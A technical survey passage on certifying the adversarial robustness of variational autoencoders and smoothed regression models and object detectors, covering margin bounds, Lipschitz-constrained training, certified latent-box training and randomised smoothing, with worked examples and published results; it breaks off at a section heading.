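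Camuto and colleagues tested this assumption on VAEs trained on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They attacked 25 images per VAE with perturbations of length up to 10, targeting the mean, the standard deviation or both. Most of the damage came through the mean, which makes the assumption reasonable for these models but does not prove it for any particular input. Fixing the standard deviation at a constant makes the assumption exactly true.

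The other gap is the first-order approximation. J describes the encoder only at x, and the error term has no stated limit. Suppose the mean of a one-number code changes at a rate of 1 for the first 0.01 of perturbation and at a rate of 100 after that. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and p = 0.98, the formula without its error term gives a margin of 0.205. But the code has already moved by 0.205 when the perturbation reaches 0.012.

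In networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the encoder mean is linear within each of many small regions. The first-order step is exact if the whole ball of perturbations lies in one region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) shows how to check this by testing whether every hyperplane that bounds the region is at least the ball's radius away from x. Without this check or some other limit on the error, the number is an estimate of a lower bound. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues call the bound approximate.

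### Estimating the margin by attack

The maximum damage attack, which Camuto and colleagues introduced, has no target image. It looks for the perturbation, up to a length limit, that pushes the reconstruction furthest from the central one:

maximise ‖g(μ(x + δ) + η ∘ s(x + δ)) − g(μ(x))‖.

The attack acts on both the mean and the standard deviation, so it tests the model more broadly than the bound does. They turn it into an estimate of the margin by lowering the length limit until the attack fails:

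1. Set the limit to 10 and run the attack.
2. Draw many codes for the attacked input, decode them, and count the share of reconstructions within r of the central one.
3. If the share is below 0.5, lower the limit by a small step and repeat.
4. When the share reaches 0.5, take the current limit as the estimate.

Suppose the share is 0.45 at a limit of 2.5 and 0.6 at a limit of 2. Apart from sampling error, the margin is then at most 2.5, but it could be below 2, since a better attack might succeed at a limit of 1. If the search for a perturbation stalls at the first limit, the procedure gives its largest possible estimate.

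Barrett and colleagues state that a failed attack would establish a margin if the optimisation were perfect and the samples unlimited. Even under those conditions, it may not establish one, because the attack maximises a distance and the definition concerns a probability. A perturbation that moves 10% of the reconstructions very far away can increase the average distance more than one that moves 60% of them just past r, but only the second breaks the condition at ε = 0.5.

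In practice the optimisation is not perfect. In *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) made small changes to each pixel to attack VAEs with standard training, using the maximum damage attack and a latent attack that maximises the change in the code's distribution. They also computed a certified limit, which the error stays below with probability at least 95% under every allowed perturbation. The table gives the mean squared errors for these VAEs.

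| Images and largest pixel change | No attack | Latent attack | Maximum damage attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.0652 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0023 | 0.0764 | 0.0922 | 0.1884 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0041 | 0.0216 | 0.0188 | 0.0340 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0041 | 0.0562 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |

On CIFAR-10 with the smaller pixel changes, the latent attack did more damage than the maximum damage attack, so the maximum damage attack missed the worst perturbation for at least some images. The certified limit is 1.6 to 2.6 times the error under the stronger attack, and the true worst-case error should lie between the two.

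*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) explains one way such attacks fail. Some layers shrink certain directions almost to zero, and the gradient that guides the attack shrinks with them. The search then settles on a weak perturbation, so the model looks more robust than it is. The paper's attack multiplies the change in the output by the sum of the changes at the intermediate layers, so layers with a usable gradient can still guide the search.

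They compared attacks on face images by looking for a single perturbation that damages many pictures. On an undefended β-VAE, a simple variant of the VAE, the new attack did about as well as the best existing one. On NVAE, a much deeper model with many layers of codes, it caused 38–57% more distortion. The older attacks on NVAE maximised the change in the codes, because attacking the output directly required too much computation. When they added a defence that corrects the codes before decoding, the new attack's advantage on the β-VAE rose to as much as 78%. Margins estimated with older attacks are therefore least trustworthy for deep or defended models.

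### The bound against the estimate

Camuto and colleagues compared the bound with the attack-based estimate on small, undefended networks. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the encoder and decoder had two hidden layers of 400 units, and the code had 20 numbers. For CIFAR-10, they used four-layer networks and a 64-number code. For each dataset, they trained five networks and tested 25 images, giving 125 network-image pairs.

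The paper describes the bound as relatively tight and its relationship to the estimate as nearly linear. That is better than one might expect, since the formula allows for the worst decoder and uses the Frobenius norm. Attacks also did less damage to pairs with larger estimated margins, as measured by how probable the original image remained given the attacked code. The formula therefore seems to be a useful way to rank inputs and models of this kind with little computation. But the estimate can be too high, so a bound that falls below it could still exceed the true margin.

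### More encoder noise

The bound's numerator contains the encoder's smallest standard deviation, which suggests that a noisier encoder is more robust. Camuto and colleagues tested this by adding a constant τ of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviation and training an MNIST model with each value. They set r = 4, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated margin increased with τ, and the models with more noise also reconstructed attacked and noisy images better. They did not test the Jacobian in the same way, because penalising it during training made the VAEs worse at generating images.

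The formula alone does not predict this result, because more noise also lowers p. The one-dimensional example can be treated as a VAE with encoder mean 2x and a decoder that returns the code unchanged. At r = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.5 lowers the bound from 0.24 to 0.22 and then 0.12. The true margin also falls, but only from 0.25 to 0.23. Adding noise to a finished model can therefore make it less robust.

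In the experiment, each model trained with its own level of noise, and more noise meant that the decoder had to produce similar pictures from codes that were further apart. The resulting smoothness of the decoder probably accounts for much of the gain. Barrett and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. When they limited the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder during training, the encoder's noise had very little effect on the estimated margin, while the Lipschitz constants had a large effect.

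### β-VAEs

A β-VAE uses a number β to scale the training penalty for encoder distributions that are far from the prior. Researchers introduced it to obtain disentangled codes, in which each number controls one recognisable feature, such as hair colour. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) reports that a related method, β-TCVAE, also makes latent attacks less successful. As β rose, the attacked input's distance from the target grew faster than reconstruction quality fell, so blurrier pictures do not fully explain the effect. The pattern was much less clear for attacks on the output.

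Camuto and colleagues use their bound to explain why β might help. They prove that the best encoder distribution for a β-VAE is proportional to

(prior probability of the code) × (probability of the input given the code)^(1/β).

As β grows, the second factor flattens and the distribution approaches the prior, which is wider. For example, suppose the code is a single number with a standard normal prior, and the model treats the input as the code plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. Raising β from 1 to 10 then raises the encoder's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers the slope of its mean from 0.99 to 0.91. Both changes increase the bound if p stays the same. But with r fixed at 0.5 and the decoder unchanged, p falls enough to reduce the bound from 0.49 to 0.43.

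On MNIST, they found that as β increased, the encoder's variance rose, the Jacobian norm fell, and the estimated margins grew across the dataset. (In three appendix captions they write that the norm increases, which is probably a slip, because they cite the same plots to support the theory.) The bound also grew with β on all three image datasets, but for that comparison they chose r so that p was 0.9. Reconstructions spread out more as β rises, so keeping p at 0.9 requires a larger r, and the larger bound comes with a looser tolerance. They also warn that when β is too large, reconstructions become so poor that the model has no margin.

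Khan and Storkey (2022) provide further support in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*. They trained models with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured sensitivity by the largest stretch in any direction instead of the Frobenius norm, and included changes in the encoder's standard deviation as well as its mean. Sensitivity fell as β rose, and perturbations along the most sensitive directions had to be longer to cause the same error.

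*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) challenges the claim that a larger β protects the output. The paper reports attacks on Fashion-MNIST models with β up to 10, using perturbations of size at most 1 and 500 pairs of original and target images. The codes moved less at large β, but the attacked reconstructions still resembled the target more than the original. The two results are compatible because an attack of size 1 may succeed against both models even if a larger β raises the margin from, say, 0.1 to 0.3.

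Later tests also give a mixed picture:

- *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) used maximum damage attacks on face images and found better reconstructions at β = 5 than at β = 1 or β = 10.
- *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) attacked 1,000 images and found a β-VAE more vulnerable than two VAEs that learned from additional information about the images. It attributes this to the β-VAE's poor disentanglement.
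- *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) lets the attacker change the code directly and finds that encouraging disentanglement may reduce robustness. A less sensitive encoder can't help against such an attack, because the attacker bypasses it.

A large β also reduces accuracy. In the experiments by Kuzina and colleagues, the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how poorly a model fits the test images, rose from 233.9 at β = 1 to 250.6 at β = 10. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in image generators, where a stronger penalty makes the latent space less sensitive to noise but blurs the reconstructions. A large fixed variance avoids that blurring, but engineers have to tune it by hand, and it doesn't account for some parts of the latent space being more sensitive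 than others. The paper's method instead trains the encoder to adjust its variance to the decoder's local sensitivity.

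## Can a margin be guaranteed before training?

Camuto and colleagues' bound depends on the encoder's Jacobian and on sampled reconstructions, so nobody can compute it until the model is trained. Barrett and colleagues instead limit in advance how steep the encoder and decoder can be, prove a margin from those limits, and then train a VAE that cannot exceed them. If the encoder also adds the same amount of noise for every input, a single margin holds for all inputs, and an engineer can calculate it before training.

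### From pictures to codes

The theorem assumes three Lipschitz constants: a for the decoder, b for the encoder's mean μ(x) and c for its standard deviation s(x). A perturbation of length d alters the input, and the model draws one code for the altered input and another, independently, for the original.

1. Two reconstructions can be more than r apart only if their codes are more than r/a apart. With r = 8 and a = 5, any two codes within 1.6 of each other decode to pictures within 8.
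2. The difference between the two codes is Gaussian, because each code is. Its centre is μ(x + δ) − μ(x), which has length at most bd.
3. In each dimension, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two encoder variances. Over all dimensions these add up to at most (cd + 2‖s‖)², where ‖s‖ is the length of the list of standard deviations at the original input.

Without a limit on the encoder, a safe distance between codes would not guarantee a safe distance between inputs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that certify a radius around a network's internal representation of an image. That radius guarantees a radius around the image only if a Lipschitz constant relates distances between representations to distances between images.

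### Two bounds on the noise

The remaining step is to bound the probability that the codes land more than r/a apart. The distance between them has no simple exact distribution, so Barrett and colleagues derive two upper bounds and use whichever is lower.

Markov's inequality needs only an average. The average squared distance between the codes is the total variance plus the squared length of the centre, so

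P(output change > r) ≤ [b²d² + (cd + 2‖s‖)²] / (r/a)².

The chi-squared bound also uses the shape of the Gaussian. The codes can be more than r/a apart only if the noise carries their difference more than r/a − bd from its centre. Dividing the noise in each dimension by its standard deviation leaves k independent standard normal draws, where k is the number of dimensions in the code. The sum of their squares has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The output change therefore exceeds r with at most the probability that this sum exceeds

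u = (r/a − bd)² / (cd + 2‖s‖)².

The square root of u is the part of the tolerance that the attack leaves over, measured in units of noise. For k ≥ 2 and u > k − 2, the probability is at most

e^((k − u)/2) × u^(k/2) / [√π × k^((k − 1)/2) × (u − k + 2)],

which falls almost exponentially once u is large.

### The margin at one input

Setting either bound equal to 1 − ε and solving for d gives a margin. A computer has to search for the solution of the chi-squared version, but Markov's inequality leads to a quadratic equation:

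(b² + c²)d² + 4c‖s‖d + 4‖s‖² − (1 − ε)(r/a)² = 0.

The margin is the positive root, if there is one. In Lemma 2, Barrett and colleagues print the solution with 4‖s‖, but it should be 4‖s‖². The square appears in the quadratic in their proof, and without it the lemma would disagree with their later theorem for fixed noise when c = 0.

The misprint is harmless when the noise is small, because the printed formula then understates the margin. With a = b = c = 5, r = 8, ‖s‖ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the correct formula gives 0.139 and the printed one gives 0.114. When ‖s‖ is above 1, the printed formula overstates the margin. With ‖s‖ = 1.2, r/a = 3.2 and ε = 0.5, it gives a positive margin where the correct one gives none. Their models allow noise this large because they only require each standard deviation to be below 1, so ‖s‖ for a ten-number code can reach almost 3.16.

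### One margin for every input

The margin still depends on the input through s(x). Barrett and colleagues remove this dependence by giving every input the same standard deviations, either during training or afterwards. Then c = 0, and the Markov margin becomes

√((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖s‖²) / b.

The chi-squared margin is

(r/a − 2‖s‖√u*) / b,

where u* is the value of u at which the tail bound equals 1 − ε.

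If a = b = 5, r = 8, the code has ten numbers and ‖s‖ = 0.1, then r/a = 1.6 and (r/a)² = 2.56.

- At ε = 0.5, Markov gives √(1.28 − 0.04)/5 = 0.22. For the chi-squared bound, u* is 11.4, which gives (1.6 − 0.2 × 3.38)/5 = 0.18.
- At ε = 0.99, Markov gives nothing, because 0.0256 − 0.04 is negative. For the chi-squared bound, u* is 23.4, which gives (1.6 − 0.2 × 4.84)/5 = 0.13.

Without noise, the margin would be r/(ab) = 0.32 at every probability level. Markov's inequality gives a smaller margin even then, because it uses only the average squared distance. Its bound must therefore also cover the case where the distance is zero on most runs and just over the tolerance on the rest. The bound multiplies the noise-free margin by √(1 − ε), which is 0.71 at ε = 0.5 but only 0.1 at ε = 0.99.

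The chi-squared bound rules out that possibility, since Gaussian noise rarely goes far beyond its usual size. The amount this bound subtracts from 1.6 rises only from 0.68 at ε = 0.5 to 0.97 at ε = 0.99. The Markov bound is better at ε = 0.5 because 0.68 is already a large deduction there. The two bounds cross at about ε = 0.68.

Most of that deduction is unnecessary, because the proof applies the limit on the total noise across all dimensions to each dimension separately. If ten dimensions share a total ‖s‖ of 0.1 equally, the difference between two codes has a standard deviation of 0.045 in each dimension, but the proof uses 0.2. With the smaller figure, the same argument gives the much better margins in the last column below.

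| ε | Markov | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with the noise of each dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | none | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.999 | none | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Keeping the noise's standard deviation fixed makes the certificate much stronger. If it could vary with c = 5, the better of the two published bounds would fall from 0.22 to 0.14 at ε = 0.5 and from 0.13 to 0.02 at ε = 0.99, because the proof would have to allow for an attacker who increases the noise as well as shifting the code.

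### Keeping the constants in training

The guarantee holds only if the constants do, so training has to enforce them everywhere, including at inputs that never occur in the data. A penalty on steep slopes does not achieve this. *ALIGN-FL* (2025), for example, limits the sensitivity of a VAE's decoder to protect private training data. Its penalty pushes the slope towards 1 at points interpolated between codes, but the decoder may be steeper elsewhere. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* likewise penalises violations that it finds by sampling noise around the training images. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) notes that such penalties perform well in practice but give no proven constant.

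Barrett and colleagues therefore build the limit into the network, using a design by Anil and colleagues. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear function, and the design gives both steps a Lipschitz constant of 1.

For the matrix, they use Björck orthonormalisation, which moves a matrix W towards the nearest one whose singular values are all 1. In its simplest form, it repeats the update

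W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

where I is the identity matrix. This replaces each singular value t with 1.5t − 0.5t³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The algorithm is differentiable, so the usual gradient methods can train through it.

Anil and colleagues found that about 15 repetitions are usually enough but take too long for wide layers, so they use two or three at each training step and more at the end. Barrett and colleagues use three and finish with 50. The certificate still holds if the repetitions stop early, apart from rounding errors, because 1.5t − 0.5t³ stays between −1 and 1 for t between 0 and 2. However, stopping early leaves some singular values below 1, which makes the network less responsive than the limit allows.

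The usual nonlinear function, ReLU, also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a network that uses it can have a much smaller slope than the constant allows. Suppose we want a network with constant 1 to compute the absolute value |x|. It can turn x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, apply ReLU, and add the results with weights of 1/√2. Both matrices have norm 1, but the output is only |x|/2, because ReLU sets one of the two numbers to zero. Anil and colleagues prove that no choice of weights fixes this, because such a ReLU network must be linear if it has slope 1 almost everywhere.

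Their alternative, GroupSort, divides the numbers into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the vector they form keeps its length. In the example, GroupSort turns the pair into (−|x|, |x|)/√2, and a final layer with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2 gives exactly |x|. Networks of this type can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

To get a constant M instead of 1, each of the L layers multiplies its output by M^(1/L). For a three-layer network with M = 5, the factor is 1.71.

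### How the trained models performed

Barrett and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using a 2017 laptop. The encoder and decoder each had three fully connected layers, with 512 units in each hidden layer, and the code usually had ten numbers. They compared the proved margins with estimates from maximum damage attacks, at r = 8 (a loose tolerance for images of this size) and ε = 0.5.

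Every estimated margin was larger than the proved one, as the theorem requires, but this is a weak check because attacks can overestimate the margin. For the global theorem, the values tried ranged from 5 to 12 for the constant M and from 0.06 to 0.25 for the noise norm. The formulas give a margin of 0.24 for the best combination and none for the worst, M = 12 with a noise norm of 0.25.

They acknowledge that the bounds are often loose. At least part of this looseness can be removed, although they suggest that it may be unavoidable for a guarantee made in advance. The decoder ends in a sigmoid, which keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. They count the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, but its steepest slope is 1/4, so a decoder built for a constant of 5 has a true constant of at most 1.25. With a = 1.25, the better bound in the worked example rises from 0.22 to 1.14 at ε = 0.5, and from 0.13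 to 1.09 at ε = 0.99.

The constrained VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE at every constant tested, and the margins grew as the constant fell. An attack designed to make a handwritten 7 come out as a 2 also worked less well on a VAE with constants of 5 than on a standard one, although larger perturbations did more damage to both.

As the estimated margin grew, the reconstructions got worse, as measured by their likelihood. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Below 5 the reconstructions were too poor, and above 10 the models were about as easy to attack as standard VAEs. With ‖s‖ = 0.1, raising both constants from 5 to 10 cuts the published margin from 0.22 to 0.05 at ε = 0.5 and removes it at ε = 0.99.

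The constraint also spreads the codes out. If two pictures are 10 apart, a decoder with a constant of 5 can produce both only from codes at least 2 apart, whereas a decoder with a larger constant could use closer codes. The codes then cover a much wider region than the prior, so a code drawn from the prior to generate a new picture may be unlike any the decoder was trained on. Increasing β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the prior, reduced the spread.

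### Does encoder noise help or hurt?

In this theorem, encoder noise only reduces the margin, but the VAEs that Camuto and colleagues trained with more noise had larger estimated margins. The two results are compatible because the theorem holds the decoder's Lipschitz constant fixed, while training with more noise lowers it.

Camuto and Willetts (2021) explain in *Variational Autoencoders* how noise changes the decoder. When training minimises squared error, the average error is the squared error of the average reconstruction plus the variance caused by the noise. A linear decoder with slope *a* turns noise of standard deviation *s* into a variance of *a*²*s*². Doubling *s* quadruples this variance for the same slope, so training produces a flatter decoder.

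We can see both effects in a model with one number. Let the inputs have standard deviation 1, let the mean code equal the input, and let the decoder multiply the code by a. The average squared error is (1 − a)² + a²s², which is lowest at a = 1/(1 + s²). The slope a is therefore 0.99 when the noise s is 0.1, and 0.5 when s is 1. With r = 1 and independent draws, the exact margins are as follows.

| Model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
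|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with noise 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Trained with noise 0.1, run with noise 1 | 0.48 | none |
| Trained and run with noise 1 | 1.99 | none |

Adding noise to the finished model halves the margin at ε = 0.5, as we would expect from the theorem. Retraining with the noise doubles it, as in the experiment. But at the stricter probability level ε = 0.9, the retrained model has no margin, because its own noise breaks the tolerance too often. The average squared error of the reconstructions also rises from 0.01 to 0.5, which is half the variance of the inputs.

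The size of the noise matters only relative to the spread of the codes. An encoder could offset doubled noise by placing its codes twice as far apart, although the penalty for straying from the prior discourages this. The same scaling applies in the theorem. In the worked example, changing a = b = 5 to a = 2.5 and b = 10 leaves the noise-free margin at 0.32 but raises the chi-squared margin at ε = 0.99 from 0.13 to 0.22, because the same noise is now smaller relative to the codes.

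Camuto and Willetts observed the flattening in trained networks. In a VAE trained on photographs of faces, raising the encoder's standard deviation from 1 to 2 made the reconstructions lose detail and look more alike. In smaller networks, estimates of the decoder's Lipschitz constant fell as the noise rose. Tests of resistance to attack were less clear because the spreads of results for different noise levels overlapped.

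However, training with noise cannot replace the built-in constraint. Their analysis relies on an inequality in which the variance of the output is at most a²‖s‖². A measured variance therefore gives a lower limit on the decoder's constant a, but a certificate needs an upper limit. They list this as a limitation. For a guarantee, it is better to fix the constants and keep the noise small.

### Certifying each input instead

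Xu and colleagues dropped both the Lipschitz constraint and the fixed noise. Their training method computes a limit on the error for each training image and adjusts the network to lower it:

1. Start with a box of inputs, in which each pixel may change by a set amount. Pass it through the encoder layer by layer to get a range for each mean and each standard deviation in the code.
2. Find a box in the latent space that contains the code with a chosen probability, whichever input in the first box the attacker picks. If a mean lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the standard deviation is at most 0.2, the interval from −0.44 to 0.44 contains that number of the code at least 95% of the time.
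3. Pass the latent box through the decoder to get a limit on the reconstruction error.

A longer code needs a wider interval for each number. For a box to contain all 64 numbers of a code with 95% probability, each interval has to contain its number with 99.92% probability. Training combines boxes for 65%, 80% and 95% probability, because a single large box can make the limit too loose to guide the network.

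The comparison of this method with Lipschitz-constrained VAEs used fully connected networks for MNIST and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. The table gives mean squared errors. The certified limits hold with at least 95% probability.

| Images and largest pixel change | No attack, Lipschitz | No attack, latent boxes | Certified limit, Lipschitz | Certified limit, latent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
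| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0038 | 0.0253 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0064 | 0.0043 | 0.0486 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0105 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0112 | 0.0062 | 0.0267 | 0.0153 |

The new method is clearly better than the Lipschitz VAE on CIFAR-10. On MNIST their certified limits on error are close, and the Lipschitz VAE has the lower one for the larger pixel changes. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255, the new method took 296 minutes to train, compared with 73 for the Lipschitz VAE. A version of the new method with a single latent box took 86 minutes and still had a lower error than the Lipschitz VAE without an attack (0.0075) and a lower certified limit (0.0219).

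The method also works outside imaging. Xu and colleagues applied it to a VAE that helps base stations estimate the state of a radio channel. For perturbations of up to 25% of the signal's average amplitude, it raised the certified signal-to-noise ratio from −2.35 to 13.88 decibels, but lowered the ratio without an attack from 17.79 to 15.82 decibels.

These certified limits come from a verifier that examines each input after training. The comparison suggests how much weaker a guarantee made before training is, although it does not test the formulas of Barrett and colleagues. Pixel changes of up to 0.3 include every perturbation of Euclidean length 0.3 and many much longer ones. The Lipschitz VAE's limit of 0.0486 corresponds to a distance of about 6.2 from the original image. By contrast, the global theorem in the worked example covers perturbations only up to length 0.15 at ε = 0.95, with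 a tolerance of 8. But the verifier's results are available only after training and apply only to the images it has examined.

Some applications need a bound in advance. Brau and colleagues describe networks that simulate audio circuits by repeating a calculation until it settles. The calculation is certain to settle only if each repetition brings any two starting points closer together, and a built-in Lipschitz limit ensures this without testing. In private training, a similar limit determines how much noise is needed to hide each person's data before anyone looks at it.

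Setting useful limits is much harder for large modern networks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trained a language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10. The model predicted 21% of the text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the proved constant to 10²⁶⁴. If a VAE's decoder had a constant that large, the noise-free margin r/(ab) would be far too small to be useful, even if the decoder were quite stable.

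## How can the output change of any model be bounded by adding noise?

Building a Lipschitz limit into a model requires control over every layer, and for large networks the proved constant can be too large to be useful. Randomised smoothing only requires running the model on noisy copies of the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function, including a class's share of the votes. For a continuous output, the smoothed model can return the mean of the noisy outputs, their median, or the centre of the smallest ball that contains half of them.

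### The certificate belongs to the smoothed model

Whichever combination we choose, the certificate limits how far the smoothed model's output can move, not the base model's. Suppose a base model returns 20 everywhere except in one thin region of the input space, where it returns 100, and 1% of the noisy copies of an input land in that region. The median of the noisy outputs is 20, and with σ = 0.25, the shift bound guarantees that it stays at 20 for every perturbation shorter than 0.58. But if the region starts 0.01 from the input, an attacker can change the base model's output from 20 to 100 with a perturbation barely longer than 0.01.

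Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the smoothed model, which takes more computation and differs in accuracy from the base model. Figueiredo and colleagues point out that this rules out smoothing where the output has to match the base model's, as in a physics simulation. Zhang and Frank object to earlier regression certificates that compare the smoothed model's output with the base model's output on the clean input. Because the deployed system returns the smoothed output, they compare it with the smoothed model's output on the clean input instead. The certificates below do the same.

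### The mean of a bounded output

Suppose every output of the base model lies between l and u. We can rescale the output so that l becomes 0 and u becomes 1, and treat the result as the probability of answering "yes" to some question. The mean over noisy copies is then the overall probability of a yes, and the Gaussian shift bound limits how much a perturbation can change it. Let m be the position of the mean within the range, from 0 at l to 1 at u. After a perturbation of length d, the mean lies between

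l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − d/σ) and l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + d/σ).

Chiang and colleagues derive this bound from the result of Salman and colleagues and explain why it is too loose for most regression. Take an age estimator with outputs between 0 and 100, a mean of 50 and d/σ = 0.5. The bound allows the mean to move between 30.9 and 69.1, even if every noisy estimate was between 49 and 51. This is because the bound uses only the mean, so it must also hold for a base model that returns 0 on half of the noisy copies and 100 on the other half.

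The bound also depends on the declared output range and on where the mean lies within it, neither of which measures the model's stability. Declaring a range of 0 to 200 widens the limits to 24 and 86, even though no output changes, and an infinite range gives no bound. With the original range, a mean of 5 instead of 50 gives limits of 1.6 and 12.6. An object detector's box edges would therefore get looser limits in the middle of the image than near its border.

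Zhang and Frank replace the range with the variance C of the noisy outputs. Their bound follows from the density ratio, which compares how likely a noisy copy is under noise centred on the perturbed input and under noise centred on the original. The change in the mean equals the average of

(output − mean) × (density ratio − 1)

over noisy copies of the original input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the standard deviations of the output and the ratio. For Gaussian noise, the ratio has variance e^(d²/σ²) − 1, so the mean moves by at most

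√C × √(e^(d²/σ²) − 1).

If the age estimates have a standard deviation of one year, the mean moves by at most 0.53 years at d/σ = 0.5, compared with 19 years under the range bound.

However, the variance has to be estimated from samples, which can miss rare, extreme outputs. If one noisy copy in 100,000 produced an output of 1,000, the variance would rise from 1 to about 10 and the true limit would rise to 1.7 years. But 5,000 samples would contain no such output 95% of the time.

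Zhang and Frank tighten the bound further by estimating the gradient of the smoothed model, which accounts for the part of the variance that comes from a steady slope. For a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, adding the gradient to the mean, variance and known range raised the average certified radius from 0.09 to 0.21. For the age estimator, the radius rose from 1.65 to 2.15. In a separate check on 100 digits, attacks broke two of the certificates. The confidence level was 95%, so a few false certificates are expected.

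### The median

Chiang and colleagues avoid both the range and the variance by taking the median of the noisy outputs. A perturbation can turn the median into, at worst, a somewhat higher or lower percentile of the original outputs:

1. Let y be the value that a share Φ(d/σ) of the noisy outputs at x do not exceed. At d/σ = 0.5, this is the 69.1st percentile.
2. "The output is at most y" is a yes/no property with probability Φ(d/σ) at x. After a perturbation of length d, the shift bound guarantees it a probability of at least Φ(d/σ − d/σ) = Φ(0), which is one half.
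3. At least half of the noisy outputs at x + δ are therefore at most y, so their median is at most y.
4. The same argument in the other direction shows that the new median is at least the percentile at Φ(−d/σ), here the 30.9th.

For the age estimator with a mean of 50, the range bound put the limits 30.9% and 69.1% of the way along the whole range, while median smoothing puts them the same percentages of the way through the sorted outputs. If all the estimates are between 49 and 51, both median smoothing limits are too.

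When the noisy outputs follow a standard normal distribution, the median is 0 and the percentile at Φ(d/σ) is d/σ, so the median moves by at most d/σ. If the outputs have standard deviation τ, the limit is τd/σ. For a linear model with weights w, τ is σ‖w‖ and the limit becomes ‖w‖d, which is the true worst case. The range bound gives no finite limit here because normal outputs are unbounded.

The bound is less useful when the noisy outputs form separate groups. If 60% of them are near 20 and 40% are near 60, the median is near 20 but the 69.1st percentile is near 60, so the certificate allows a change of about 40. Using the mean instead of the median would give about 36, which the base model never returns.

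In practice, we have to estimate the percentiles from samples. Chiang and colleagues sort the outputs of n noisy copies and pick one that is a little more extreme than the percentile they need. The number of sampled outputs below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution, which determines how much more extreme the chosen output must be for a given confidence level. They used 2,000 copies, σ = 0.25, perturbations shorter than 0.36 and a confidence level of 99.999%. The upper percentile is then 92.5, which corresponds to the 1,850th output in the sorted list, but they need roughly the 1,900th to reach that confidence level. With 2,000 copies, even the largest output gives a bound at this confidence level only for perturbations up to about 2.5σ, or 0.63.

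### Certifying an object detector

An object detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy copy to the next. If the third box contains a dog in one list and a car in another, a median over third boxes is meaningless. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide the boxes into bins by label and by position on a 3 × 3 grid, sort each bin by location and fill the gaps with placeholder entries. They then certify each coordinate separately and require a 50% overlap with the true box, measured as shared area divided by combined area.

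This test is demanding because even a perfectly placed square box fails if each edge can move inwards by more than about 15% of the box's width. The limits also have to span roughly the middle 90% of the noisy boxes.

They tested three pretrained detectors on 5,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of objects found.

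| Detector | Base model | Smoothed model | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

The detectors had not been trained on noisy images, so a separate network, the denoiser, removes most of the noise before detection. Without this step, YOLOv3's smoothed score fell to about 9% and its certified score to 0.4%. The denoiser does not weaken the proof, because we can treat it as part of the base model.

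Larger perturbations mainly reduce precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. The next table covers 500 images and counts only boxes that YOLOv3 reported with high confidence. Without an attack, precision was 89.3% and recall, the share of objects found, was 16.1%.

| Perturbation length up to | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
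| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Precision falls faster because the calculation has to include every false box that an attacker might create. The true robustness is probably much higher than these figures, since an attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 reduced recall by only 1.1%. But that attack was fairly weak, with 20 steps and five noise samples per gradient.

### A ball that holds half the outputs

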